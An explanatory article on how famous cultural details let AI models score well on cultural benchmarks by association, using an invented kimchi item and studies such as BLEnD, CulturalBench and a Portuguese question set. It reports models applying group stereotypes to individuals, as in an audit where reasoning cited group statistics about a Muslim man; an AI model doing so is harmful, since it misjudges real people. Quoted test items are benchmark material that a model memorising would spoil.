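# Cultural stereotypes as answer cues in AI benchmarks

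## How a famous cultural detail can give away the answer

A cultural benchmark tests how well an AI language model handles questions about everyday life in a particular society, such as what people eat, how they greet each other, and what they do on public holidays. Researchers write these tests because models learn mostly from English text with a Western slant but have users all over the world. Many of the questions mention a food or custom for which the society is famous abroad. A model can then get credit for cultural understanding just by matching two words that often appear together in the text it learned from.

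*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving the problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. In a cultural benchmark, the phenomenon might be knowledge of daily life in South Korea, the task might be answering a few hundred questions about it, and the metric might be the percentage of correct answers.

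One test question, with everything the test-taker sees and the rule for scoring it, is an item. Here is an invented one:

> Min-jun lives in Seoul and is taking a dish to a friend's dinner. Which is he most likely to take? (A) kimchi (B) hummus (C) guacamole (D) borscht

The correct answer, here kimchi, is called the key, and the wrong answers are called distractors. Kimchi is also a famous detail, meaning a food, custom, name or place that outsiders readily connect with a group. In this item it works as a cue, which lets a test-taker find the key without the knowledge that the writer wanted to test. Someone who knows nothing about Korean dinners can answer correctly just by knowing that kimchi is Korean, or that the other three dishes are not.

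This item is crude, but real benchmarks are built the same way. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) created *BLEnD*, a widely used test of everyday knowledge, by collecting questions such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack and having people from 16 countries and regions answer them. The multiple-choice version puts a place's own answer alongside answers from other places. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, describe an extended edition in which each of the four options comes from a different country or region, and the correct one is the answer with the most local votes. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) lists the origins of one BLEnD item's options as North Korea, Algeria, Assam and Greece. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) also describes using one local answer and three foreign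 ones.

Myung and colleagues told their question writers to avoid stereotypical questions, and foreigners may never have heard of a common preschool snack. But a stereotype can still give away the answer to a BLEnD item, as it does with a Min-jun item, whenever the local answer happens to be the famous one.

### Three places where the detail can act

A famous detail in a question can reveal which culture it is about. If a question mentions Seoul and the name Min-jun, both details point to Korea, and without them nothing would favour kimchi over borscht as the answer. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from an Indonesian example. Mrs Gabe wants a fabric souvenir for her daughter-in-law, the question names the province of North Sumatra, and the options are three traditional cloths. Answering only requires matching the province to a cloth. Permadi and colleagues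 worry that such questions let models exploit shallow cues.

Signalling the country can raise a model's score considerably. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, had annotators write 327 questions about Portugal that avoid naming it, then ran models with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. The instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 36% to 78%. It made practically no difference on 232 questions written in the style of BLEnD, which Branco and colleagues attribute to the country names and other scope information that such questions already contain. Part of the 42-point gain comes from resolving ambiguity, since a question like "Who was the first king?" has no definite answer until the country is specified.

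When the famous detail is the answer marked correct, the benchmark treats the stereotype as correct. Branco and colleagues see this as a constant temptation, because a question about what people in a country usually do calls for a generic statement, such as "Italians eat pasta", which people accept although it has many exceptions. The answers then tend towards tourist clichés.

When the same detail appears in a distractor, the item penalises reliance on the stereotype. If Min-jun's host has asked for fruit, and strawberries replace borscht as an option, a model that answers by association still picks kimchi and gets the item wrong. Some test-makers do this deliberately. In *C-Mining* (2026), the prompt for generating questions lists "stereotypical traps" as one kind of wrong option to include. In the benchmark of *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), 256 of the 888 distractors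 are classed as "shallow description", meaning that they fit the surface pattern of a custom but miss its sense.

BBQ, an American benchmark of social stereotypes, includes questions about people from different groups where the text does not say who did something. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) explains that the correct answer to these questions is "Unknown", so naming the person who fits the stereotype is an error. Other BBQ questions add a sentence that establishes the answer, which sometimes matches the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it. Models are more accurate when the answer matches the stereotype, according to the summary of BBQ's results in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026). A cultural question whose correct answer is kimchi gives models the same advantage.

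### Why association is enough

A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. If "Korean" and "kimchi" appear near each other in thousands of documents, the model is likely to predict "kimchi" after a sentence about a man in Seoul holding a dish. It can do this without using any information about hosts, guests or manners.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced this mechanism with a prompt much like the Min-jun item: "My neighbor is [culture]. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures from OLMo-7B, a small model with searchable training text. For each dish that came up, they searched for training documents that mention the dish close to the culture's name and mention few other cultures. They then calculated what share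 of all documents mentioning the dish fit this description. If a culture's share was far above the average across cultures (at least 2.6 standard deviations), they classed the dish as memorised for that culture, as they did with miso soup.

By this measure 46% of the foods came from memorised links. The rest included all-purpose answers such as chicken or rice, and dishes that the model had memorised for one culture and produced for another. OLMo-7B is now very old, and outsiders cannot repeat the count on a commercial model whose training text is secret, so the percentage is weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism is more useful, and there is some evidence that newer models store such links internally. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports an internal feature (a pattern of activity that responds to one topic) for Mediterranean olive oil, which Greece,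 Italy, Spain and Turkey share.

Li and colleagues regard memorised links as desirable. If someone asks for a story set in Japan, "miso soup" is a better detail than "meat". The links become a problem when a test treats them as proof of more than memorisation.

A famous option can also give away the answer when the question is hidden. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, give the example of a question with the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo. If Paris is the correct answer, its prominence is a cue. They took exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science, hid the questions, and measured how prevalent each option was in large bodies of text. Always choosing the most prevalent option beat random guessing by up to 9.0%. The effect is modest, and these were science exams, but it adds to whatever the question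 gives away. Zotos and colleagues point out that Antananarivo becomes the prominent option if the question asks for an African capital. Similarly, mentioning Seoul in a question makes kimchi the prominent option. More generally, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) finds that in many multiple-choice benchmarks, most models can beat guessing from the options alone.

### What a high score fails to show

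Knowing that kimchi is Korean is still useful knowledge for a model, so whether the Min-jun item is a bad one depends on what people claim based on it.

This is the problem of construct validity, which psychologists studied long before language models existed. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a model's capabilities are constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. Messick's classic account, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The Min-jun item is decent evidence for a developer's claim that a model can match well-known dishes to countries, but almost no evidence for a claim that the model understands Korean social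 life.

Messick calls this problem construct-irrelevant easiness. Extraneous clues let some test-takers answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the construct, which makes their scores too high. The Min-jun item also has the opposite fault he describes, which is being too narrow for its construct. It doesn't address what a guest in Seoul owes a host, whether the friend is older, or what kind of dinner it is, so someone who knows one Korean word gets the same mark as someone who knows all of this.

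Scores from the BLEnD family show how much the question format can change a result. Ousidhoum and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, an older model, as a baseline. It averaged 92.7% on multiple-choice questions and 59.5% on short-answer questions. Cues don't explain the whole gap. Blind guessing earns 25% with four options, and the two averages cover different mixes of languages and places. The short-answer scoring is also strict. When one team in the competition had people re-mark its Persian answers, the answers scored 18 points higher than they had under automatic scoring. Still, a reader who saw only the 92.7% would get a very different idea of the model. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2025) tested models on realistic situations and also marked the quality of their reasoning. They conclude that scoring answers only as right or wrong systematically overestimates cultural competence.

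Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

### A wrong measurement, and perhaps a worse model

The harm described so far is a wrong measurement. A model gets credit for understanding it may not have, and anyone who reads the score as a measure of understanding is misinformed, even if no developer acts on it.

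A stereotype can also grow stronger because of the test. That is a causal claim with several links, and each could fail on its own:

1. The benchmark contains enough items in which the stereotyped answer earns the point.
2. A model that leans harder on the association therefore scores higher than an otherwise similar one.
3. Developers act on the score. They may pick the higher-scoring version for release, or they may train on the items or on others like them.
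4. The resulting model leans on the association outside the test too, in conversations where it does not fit.
5. Users, or the people whom an automated decision concerns, bear the consequences.

Bean and colleagues write that benchmarks help determine which model improvements count as useful. Ousidhoum and colleagues find it plausible that the makers of Gemini and GPT-5 fine-tuned (further trained) them on earlier versions of BLEnD, since some competition entries using such models had perfect scores in certain places. *VideoNorms* (2025) warns that when models are over-optimised to a metric, high performance does not necessarily mean cultural competence. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) says that benchmarks inform decisions in education, labour and public services.

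### When a true statement becomes a stereotype

Kimchi is a good answer, since the question says "most likely" and plenty of people in Seoul eat kimchi, while borscht is an implausible choice. Famous details aren't always a foreigner's invention, either. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) surveyed people in several countries about what matters most in their culture, and one French respondent named the baguette, the beret and snails.

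Whether a generalization is a stereotype depends on how a person or a model uses it. "Koreans eat kimchi" can be a rough report of what is common in a group, which allows for Koreans who don't. It becomes a stereotype when someone applies it to a member of the group, or to a situation, while ignoring the evidence about that case. If all we know about Min-jun is that he lives in Seoul, kimchi is a reasonable guess among those four dishes. But if the item adds that he runs a Mexican restaurant and always brings his own guacamole, answering "kimchi" is stereotyping, even though the sentence about Koreans is still just as true. *The Culture Within* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own list of national norms, which it treats as common expectations that become stereotypes if readers take them as rules that every person follows. *VideoNorms* calls this mistake by its technical name, the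 ecological fallacy, which means inferring an individual's traits from national averages.

Local people may agree only loosely on the typical answer. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 of the five local votes. Such an answer key is a reasonable summary of a small group's answers, but a fair number of its members answered differently.

Treating a generalisation about a group as evidence about one person can do more harm than a wrong guess about a dish. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, includes a prompt in which a Muslim man with a backpack walks into a shop and the model continues the story. In 34.2% of the written reasoning traces that ended in a stereotyped answer, the model cited a supposed statistic about the group as evidence about the man. Flattering or neutral generalisations may also be harmful, which *From Language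 to Country to Valence* (2026) lists as a separate concern. Models may also be more likely to treat people as individuals if they come from certain countries. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested cases where a person's preference conflicted with a cultural custom. It found that a Llama model favoured the preference most often for countries such as Australia and Canada, and the custom most often for Bangladesh, South Sudan and Pakistan. The paper suggests that this may reflect the training data more than the countries.

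One benchmark can mark an association as correct while another marks it as wrong, because the wording of a generalisation does not determine how it is being used. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sort 20 benchmarks by how they treat culture, and place BLEnD among those that test it as knowledge to recall and BBQ among those that look for bias. The Min-jun item belongs with BLEnD. If it instead asked which dish he took and included "cannot tell" as an option, it would belong with BBQ, and kimchi would be the wrong answer.

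## Deciding what to measure and whether the correct answer is a stereotype

The writer of a benchmark item has to decide what it should measure before judging whether kimchi is a fair answer. The item may test knowledge of a culture, the ability to adapt to it, or another skill, such as arithmetic, with the culture only as a setting. A famous detail can be legitimate in each case, but for different reasons.

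A question can have a culture's famous detail as its answer if the test is only meant to measure knowledge of well-known facts. To test for more than that, the writer can put the famous detail in the question and ask about something people learn only from familiarity with the culture. Outsiders who know anything about Igbo hospitality in Nigeria tend to know that hosts offer kola nut. One item in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five lobes, and knowing that kola nuts are an Igbo custom doesn't help answer it.

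In a test of adaptation, the right answer depends on the situation. *CultureConverse* (2026) runs simulated conversations in which a user asks a model for help. One user lives in a tiny flat with only a wok and a rice cooker, and is cooking dinner for a client from the Malaysian state of Kelantan who likes village-style comfort food. The model suggests rice, turmeric-fried fish and water spinach with shrimp paste, which suit the equipment. It assumes that the guest is Muslim, rules out pork and alcohol, and tells the user to ask him about dietary restrictions. This is a fair use of a generalisation because the guest can correct it. The user then asks what to do without fish or shrimp paste, so a model that could only name the region's famous dishes would soon be unable to help.

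When the culture is only a setting, the stereotypical detail should not affect the answer. For example, if Min-jun buys three jars of kimchi at 8,000 won each and pays with a 50,000-won note, his change is 26,000 won, and it would be the same if he had bought jam at that price. The kimchi is not a flaw in this item, but a correct answer should not be counted as evidence that a model knows about Korean culture.

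AlKhamissi and colleagues divide the field differently, with categories not only for benchmarks of knowledge and bias but also for shared preferences (usually taken from surveys) and for what people do in particular situations. They conclude that most prominent benchmarks cover only knowledge and preferences, whereas anthropologists see culture as changing, disputed and dependent on the situation. They chose their 20 benchmarks by hand and don't claim the sample is statistically representative, so the review is better evidence of which faults occur than of how common they are.

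Specialists can disagree about which purpose a benchmark serves. The review lists BLEnD under both knowledge and performance, and the review's appendix describes BLEnD as placing models in realistic conversations, such as planning food for the Korean festival of Chuseok. But Myung and colleagues published single, direct questions with no conversation around them. A reader who relied on the appendix would think a BLEnD score measures adaptation, but it mostly measures recall.

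AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend items built around scenarios. Reviewers for *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) flagged scenarios that were too obvious and looked for ones with several plausible readings that bring out differences between cultures. Such items are harder to answer by association, but they are also harder to mark, because the writer has to explain why only one of the plausible readings earns the point.

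### Why "usually" questions attract stereotypes

Questions about what people in a country usually do call for generic statements, such as "Italians eat pasta", which don't specify how many people do something or how often. People can accept a generic statement even when it is false of most of the group, sometimes because the feature is striking or sets the group apart. For example, "mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds right, although most mosquitoes don't carry it. It is therefore unclear whether the correct answer to such a question should be the most common practice or the most distinctive one.

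Branco and colleagues give an example from BLEnD: "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" The word "usually" suggests a frequency, but the people answering haven't measured how often each drink is ordered. They might think of what they order themselves, what their friends order, or what seems most Spanish. Branco and colleagues argue that people don't settle on one answer because they notice different generalisations about the same subject. Another of their examples, about what people in Greece do to celebrate New Year's Day, invites answers based on what looks picturesque to a visitor.

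Voting doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose five Spaniards answer the nightclub question. Three name different drinks, and the other two name the same cliché, which wins with two votes. BLEnD's rules for multiple-choice questions would allow this, because they discard a question for lack of agreement only when every answer has a single vote.

Branco and colleagues argue from examples, which show that a stereotyped key can happen but not how often it does. BLEnD's published votes give a slightly better idea. These are the leading answers to a question about street food in eight of its countries and regions, with five people answering in each and some giving more than one answer:

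| Place | Leading answer | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | tacos | 5 |
| South Korea | stir-fried rice cakes | 4 |
| Algeria | couscous | 4 |
| United Kingdom | kebabs, burgers, fish and chips | 2 each |
| China | roasted sausage | 3 |
| Azerbaijan | doner kebab | 5 |
| Ethiopia | chips | 4 |
| West Java | cilok (tapioca balls), meatballs | 2 each |

An outsider could guess tacos or couscous from the country's name alone, but few would guess doner kebab for Azerbaijan or chips for Ethiopia. The same question can therefore have a stereotypical correct answer for one country and an unexpected one for another, so someone has to judge each answer separately.

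When the correct answer is unexpected, a question can reveal that a model relies on the famous one. Myung and colleagues had reviewers examine wrong answers from GPT-4, the best model they tested in 2024. GPT-4 often answered food questions about West Java with seblak, one of the region's most famous dishes, whatever the question was. The reviewers classed 48% of the wrong answers they examined for Ethiopia as stereotypical. GPT-4 is long out of date, but it is easy to check newer models for the same error.

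### One set of questions for many countries

BLEnD was designed to compare countries on the same questions. At least two native annotators from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories, such as food, family and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one place, which left 500 templates. They put each country's name into each template and had native speakers translate the results.

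Five people answered each question for their own country, with up to three short answers each. Most had lived there for over half their lives, although the team couldn't fully meet that condition for North Korea. One or two other people per country removed invalid answers and merged different wordings of the same answer. In the short-answer version, a model scores a point if its response contains any of the answers people gave. The multiple-choice version accepts only the answer with the most votes, and if several answers are correct, it has a separate question for each.

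The guidelines for question writers include a rule against stereotypes, with the example of asking who bears more responsibility for looking after children at home. This rule excludes questions about stereotyped topics but not questions with stereotyped answers, so a question about street food is allowed even if the answer is tacos. Writers also had to avoid factual questions as much as possible and make sure that answers were short and concrete. Together, these instructions favour the generic questions that Branco and colleagues criticise. Answerers were told that no answer was correct or incorrect, but the team later used their answers to mark models right or wrong.

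Reusing questions across countries produced some absurd ones. Branco and colleagues found a BLEnD item asking for the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it. To guard against this, the multiple-choice version drops a question everywhere if anyone in any country marks it "not applicable to our culture". But this also removes good questions. One objection from China is enough to delete a Thanksgiving question for the United States, where it makes sense. The remaining questions fit all 16 places, so they are unlikely to be about what is most particular to any of them.

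Less obviously, translation can change the question. When asked for a popular weekend activity with a child, three people in Northern Nigeria said sweeping and one said washing. The Hausa version uses the phrase *aikin gida*, which normally means housework, so they were probably answering a different question from everyone else. The couscous in the table may have a similar explanation, since the Arabic version asks Algerians about *al-aklat al-sha'biya*, popular or traditional dishes, while the English asks about street food. If so, the translation led people to name the national dish, which made the answer key more stereotyped.

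For the SemEval-2026 competition, Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD from 16 to 33 language-culture pairs. They reused the original questions, translating them for places such as Japan and Sweden and changing only the country for Australia. At least five local speakers answered each new set. They could mark a question as not applying to their culture, as a Bulgarian might with one about the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the team kept those responses. Native speakers also checked each multiple-choice question and flagged it for removal if it had more than one correct option. This check is an improvement, since an answer from another country used as a wrong option may also be common locally. It doesn't address correct answers that are stereotypes, because a question with tacos as its only correct option passes.

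The best multiple-choice system in the competition, which used GPT-5-mini and a debate among several copies of a model, scored 97.47% across 30 places. Another strong team, Pinetree, instructed its models to prefer widespread everyday behaviour, follow the nationally prominent custom where regions differ, and ignore exaggerated stereotypes unless these match what most people really do. Those instructions are sensible for predicting which answer won a local vote, but they would work poorly for a user from a region with a different custom.

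### Checking every option separately

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) started from people's own observations instead of shared templates. A writer described something from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned the description into a question with four options, which the writer edited, tried on a model and then revised to make it harder.

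After a first check by the researchers, just over 3,000 questions remained, and each went to five people from the relevant country or region. They could select several options, or say that none was correct or that they didn't know. A question was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. This standard is much stricter than BLEnD's, where an answer can count as correct with two votes.

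Agreement still doesn't rule out a stereotype. Chiu and colleagues ignored the questions and used a text-embedding model to choose whichever option was closest to the country's name. Such a model represents words as lists of numbers, with related words close together. This method scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing, which is direct evidence that many of the correct answers are more strongly associated with the country than the wrong options are. The result also suggests a limit, because this particular method got most questions wrong.

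The harder version of CulturalBench turns each four-option question into four true-or-false questions, so the model judges each option without seeing the others. The model earns the point only if all four judgements are right. If it judges each option correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability *p*⁴. Random guessing would therefore score 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

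OpenAI's o1 had the best score of any model on both versions, with 89.6% on the multiple-choice questions and about 61% on the harder version. Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule. If the individual judgements are independent, 61% corresponds to getting about 88% of them right, and the human score of 92.4% on both versions corresponds to about 98%. So people did better than o1, but by less than a comparison of 92% and 61% suggests. Newer models have replaced all 29 that Chiu and colleagues tested, but the comparison between the formats is still useful.

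Judging each option separately also shows whether a model stops at the famous answer. Chiu and colleagues ask which utensils Chinese people usually use. Chopsticks are the obvious answer, but people also use spoons, depending on the food. On the harder version, the models averaged 49.6% for questions with one correct option and 20.9% for those with several. People's scores differed by only 6.1 percentage points between the two kinds of question. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on one answer when several are right. The gap is large enough to take seriously, though its exact size is uncertain because only 142 questions had several correct answers.

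Branco and colleagues instead take the same example as evidence that CulturalBench, too, relies on generic questions. Both points can be true, because "What do Chinese people usually use?" is a vague question, and a model that rejects "spoon" is still wrong about China. Judging the options separately reduces the vagueness, because nobody has to decide whether spoons are more typical than chopsticks.

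### What people consider important, and what they share

A test can have a defensible answer to every question and still give a stereotyped picture of a culture if too many questions are about things outsiders notice. In BLEnD, 21% of the question templates and about a third of the multiple-choice questions are about food, according to Myung and colleagues' counts.

*Cultural Authenticity* used a model to sort open-ended survey answers from nine countries into 11 categories of things that people consider important in their culture, plus one for anything else. On average, architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the labels, customs 14%, and food 7%. Food made up 14% in France but less than 4% in South Korea, where communication made up almost 14%. A test of Korean culture built mainly around dishes would miss most of what the South Korean respondents named.

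The study then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country's culture, and compared the categories they covered with the survey. For GPT-4o and Claude, the match was worse for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. The three models made very similar errors, with correlations above 0.97. They overemphasised some cultural markers and neglected the social practices and values that people had named. Nine countries are too few to firmly establish a trend, and these models are no longer current. The survey question also mentioned "artefacts", which may have encouraged people to name buildings and objects. A practice can also be common without anyone considering it important, so these percentages don't determine how many food questions a test should include, but they are a reason to ask local people what it should cover before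 writing any items.

Food also crosses borders, so it is risky to treat a dish as belonging to one country. Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Anthropology of Food*, asked two small models which foods were familiar or easy to get in each of 170 countries. They recorded the probability that the models gave to about 3,500 foods, and grouped countries with similar results. Within continents, the odds of two countries being in the same group were 2.6 to 3.7 times as high if they had shared a colonial ruler. There were few links between groups.

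In delivery companies' reports, by contrast, pizza was a staple in Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates, and people in Canada, New Zealand and the United States often ordered Indian dishes such as butter chicken and biryani. Riabi and colleagues conclude that the models reflect historical categories more than what people now eat. This evidence is suggestive at best. The grouping method kept only each country's closest matches, which limits the links between groups from the start, and delivery orders don't represent home cooking or people who can't afford delivery. The study also used mostly English names for the foods.

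If an item about dinner in Delhi offers biryani, pizza, borscht and sushi, with biryani marked correct, pizza may also be a good answer. A model that rejects pizza because it is Italian is then scored as correct even though it relies on an outdated idea of India. BLEnD excluded wrong options that resembled an answer from the target country, but with only five respondents, a common food can easily go unmentioned.

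### The case for typical answers

An answer key can be good even if its answers are typical. All five Mexicans in BLEnD named tacos as a street food, and rejecting that answer would be a mistake. People also expect a model to know about everyday practices when they ask it for help. Myung and colleagues built BLEnD because this knowledge is often missing from sources such as Wikipedia, and their results show that models can miss what is ordinary to local people. The models they tested averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States, but only 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

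A test writer who avoids everything typical may end up with trivia. Branco and colleagues object to tests made from encyclopaedic facts as much as they object to clichés. They note that most Portuguese people live in buildings with an average of three to seven floors, but don't consider this part of their culture. Such facts are also easy to find online, so questions about them do little to distinguish models that know a culture well from those that don't. Tests limited to proverbs or to a single politeness ritual also avoid clichés, but they cover only a small part of a culture.

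An answer can be typical locally, famous abroad, or both. Doner kebab is typical in Azerbaijan but isn't an obvious guess, so it is an especially good answer key. Tacos are both typical in Mexico and famous abroad, so the key is accurate, but a model that gives it shows little more than that it recognizes a well-known association. Keys that are famous abroad but that local people don't regard as common should be rejected, because the benchmark would reward a mistake.

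### Accepting a key

A writer or reviewer can go through these steps for each item, in order:

1. Write down the claim that a correct answer should support. If it is about a skill such as arithmetic, replace the cultural detail with a neutral one and make sure that the answer stays the same.
2. Ask local people whether the question makes sense where they live. If it doesn't, remove it for that place, or make "this does not apply" the key. Read the translation as well as the original.
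3. Identify what makes the key correct. It could be a fact, a measurement of what people do, or the opinion of a few people about what is typical. If it is only opinion, ask more people, or reword the question so that it asks what local people most often name.
4. Have local people judge every option separately. If a wrong option is also acceptable, replace it or accept both answers. Where opinions are spread widely, scoring against the whole distribution may be fairer than choosing one winner.
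5. Ask whether someone who knew only the country's name would choose the key. If so, accept it for a claim about well-known associations. For a claim about deeper knowledge or adaptation, rewrite the question so that the answer depends on something more than the name.

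## Writing the question without signalling the culture

One way to stop a model from matching a dish to a country is to leave the country out of the question, but other details can still identify it. If the writer deletes "Seoul" from the Min-jun item, the name still suggests Korea. Changing the name to "a man" doesn't solve the problem if the question is in Korean.

### What each signal gives away

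A country's name usually narrows the answer most, because it shows whose customs the question is about. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o delete the country names from CulturalBench questions, and cut each question to two options. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, then chose the local answer 75% of the time. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" raised this to 86%. When they asked which of two cities the user probably lived in, one of them American, adding the sentence raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100%.

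Place names, currencies and famous dishes signal a culture much as the country's name does. Veselovsky and colleagues also put a single word before the question, such as "baklava", "Istanbul" or "lira" for Turkey. This removed much of the difference between models that were told the country and models that had to infer it from the language alone. Replacing "in Turkey" with a mention of baklava therefore does little to hide the culture.

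Personal names are less reliable signals. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added 900 names from 30 cultures to requests for suggestions on topics such as food and clothing. Korean, Russian and Indian names shifted the suggestions strongly towards the presumed culture, while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had a weak effect, so "Min-jun" is probably a stronger cue than "Maria".

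The language of a question only narrows the answer to the places where people speak it, and French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. Models don't always use even this much information. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) measured these defaults with 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", asked in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses from 32 models included the American answer. Coincidences, such as Indonesia and the United States having the same drinking age, would explain only 26%. The models usually gave the American answer alongside a local one, and replaced the local answer completely in only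 6.5% of responses. Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more speakers, so a question in Portuguese is more likely to get an answer about Brazil than about Portugal.

Language can also affect the score when the question names the country. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on cultural questions from 13 places, in English and in the local language, naming the country in both versions. Models often scored better in English, but they also did better in English on questions unrelated to culture. After adjusting for this, Zhang and colleagues found an advantage for the local language in nearly every case. Translation may explain part of that advantage, since the neutral questions were originally written in English and the cultural ones in the local language, and each kind may have lost something when translated.

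### The Portuguese guidelines

Branco and colleagues wrote their guidelines for Tuguesice-PT, the set of 327 questions about Portugal, to keep most of these signals out. They argue that people don't begin a question to a chatbot with "in Spain" or "in the US", so a test should show what a model assumes without that help. The guidelines cover the form of the question, the point of view, and the power to tell models apart. These are the main rules, with the examples slightly shortened:

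| Rule | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a fact | Who is right about legalising abortion? | When did the capital's newest bridge open? |
| Allow only one answer | What is the main public transport in large cities? | When was the republican revolution? |
| Be specific to Portuguese culture | Where do people surf the world's biggest waves? | How many World Cups has the national team won? |
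| Ask what anyone raised in Portugal knows | Who founded the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*? | Who was the first king? |
| Avoid stereotypes and slang | What do people usually say about politics? | (no example) |
| Leave out the country and proper names | Which Portuguese city is the "Venice of Portugal"? | When was the republican revolution? |
| Prefer questions that chatbots get wrong | Which athlete is the "black panther"? | When were the first elections after the dictatorship? |
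| Have a different answer in other Portuguese-speaking countries | What was the 20th-century dictatorship called? | When did the current democracy begin? |

The rule about specificity shows what Branco and colleagues mean by an insider's point of view. The answer to the surfing question is Nazaré, in Portugal, but the question is about a world record that foreigners also know. Branco and colleagues deliberately left Portuguese culture undefined in the guidelines and let the writers, nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25, decide what it covers. A separate team checked their questions. Many of the rejected examples are questions the students proposed, so people who grew up in a country can still write about it from an outsider's point of view.

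The rule against stereotypes is only a short warning. The rules requiring a fact and a single answer do more to keep stereotypes out, because they exclude questions about what people "usually" do. But they don't exclude famous answers. Another accepted question asks who has scored the most goals for the national football team, and the answer is Cristiano Ronaldo, possibly the most famous Portuguese person alive. Leaving out the country makes this question harder only if the model doesn't guess Portugal.

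Many of the accepted examples are also about dates and office-holders that children learn at school or that anyone can look up. Branco and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for relying on encyclopaedic facts, but their own rules encourage writers to use them. Their questions can also signal the culture. One accepted example asks for the "capital of stone soup", a Portuguese dish, and another rule requires the Portuguese of Portugal, where a bus is an *autocarro* rather than the Brazilian *ônibus*.

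### What the scores measure

Gemini wasn't the only model that did much better on Tuguesice-PT when told to assume a Portuguese context. Branco and colleagues ran seven models on these questions and on the BLEnD-style ones. Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training on the Portuguese of Portugal, and Sabiá is a model trained for Brazilian Portuguese. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

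| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD-style, question alone | BLEnD-style, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.78 | 77.68 | 55.17 | 54.74 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.76 | 60.86 | 51.72 | 53.45 |
| Llama 70B | 25.69 | 63.30 | 50.00 | 51.29 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.60 | 57.19 | 43.97 | 46.98 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.31 | 38.53 | 41.81 | 42.67 |
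| Llama 8B | 9.79 | 40.37 | 40.52 | 43.97 |
| Sabiá 7B | 7.95 | 27.83 | 19.83 | 31.03 |

Branco and colleagues regard the scores without the instruction as the real measure of alignment with Portuguese culture, and the gains from the instruction as inflation. They note that Gervásio 70B beats Llama 70B by 14 points on their questions but by less than 2 on the BLEnD-style ones. They conclude that their guidelines produce a test that better distinguishes a specialised model from a general one.

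However, the instruction contains no Portuguese history. If Gemini can answer 78% of the questions when told they are about Portugal, it already had most of that knowledge. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question such as "Who was the first king?" may only show that the model answered for a different country. The 36% therefore largely measures which country Gemini defaults to.

The comparison between Llama and Gervásio supports this reading. Without the instruction, Gervásio 70B led by 46 questions. With it, Llama does slightly better at both sizes, by eight questions for the larger models and six for the smaller ones, which are best treated as ties. On this evidence, the extra training mostly taught Gervásio to assume a Portuguese context. But these scores can't rule out that it also taught Gervásio some facts while making it worse at following instructions.

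The way the questions were chosen also lowers the scores. Writers were supposed to prefer questions that chatbots got wrong, and to make sure the answer differed in other Portuguese-speaking countries. These rules favour questions on which a model fails by assuming Brazil. Up to the 2022 tournament, Portugal had won no World Cups and Brazil had won five, so a model that answers "five" is wrong here but would be right for most people who ask in Portuguese.

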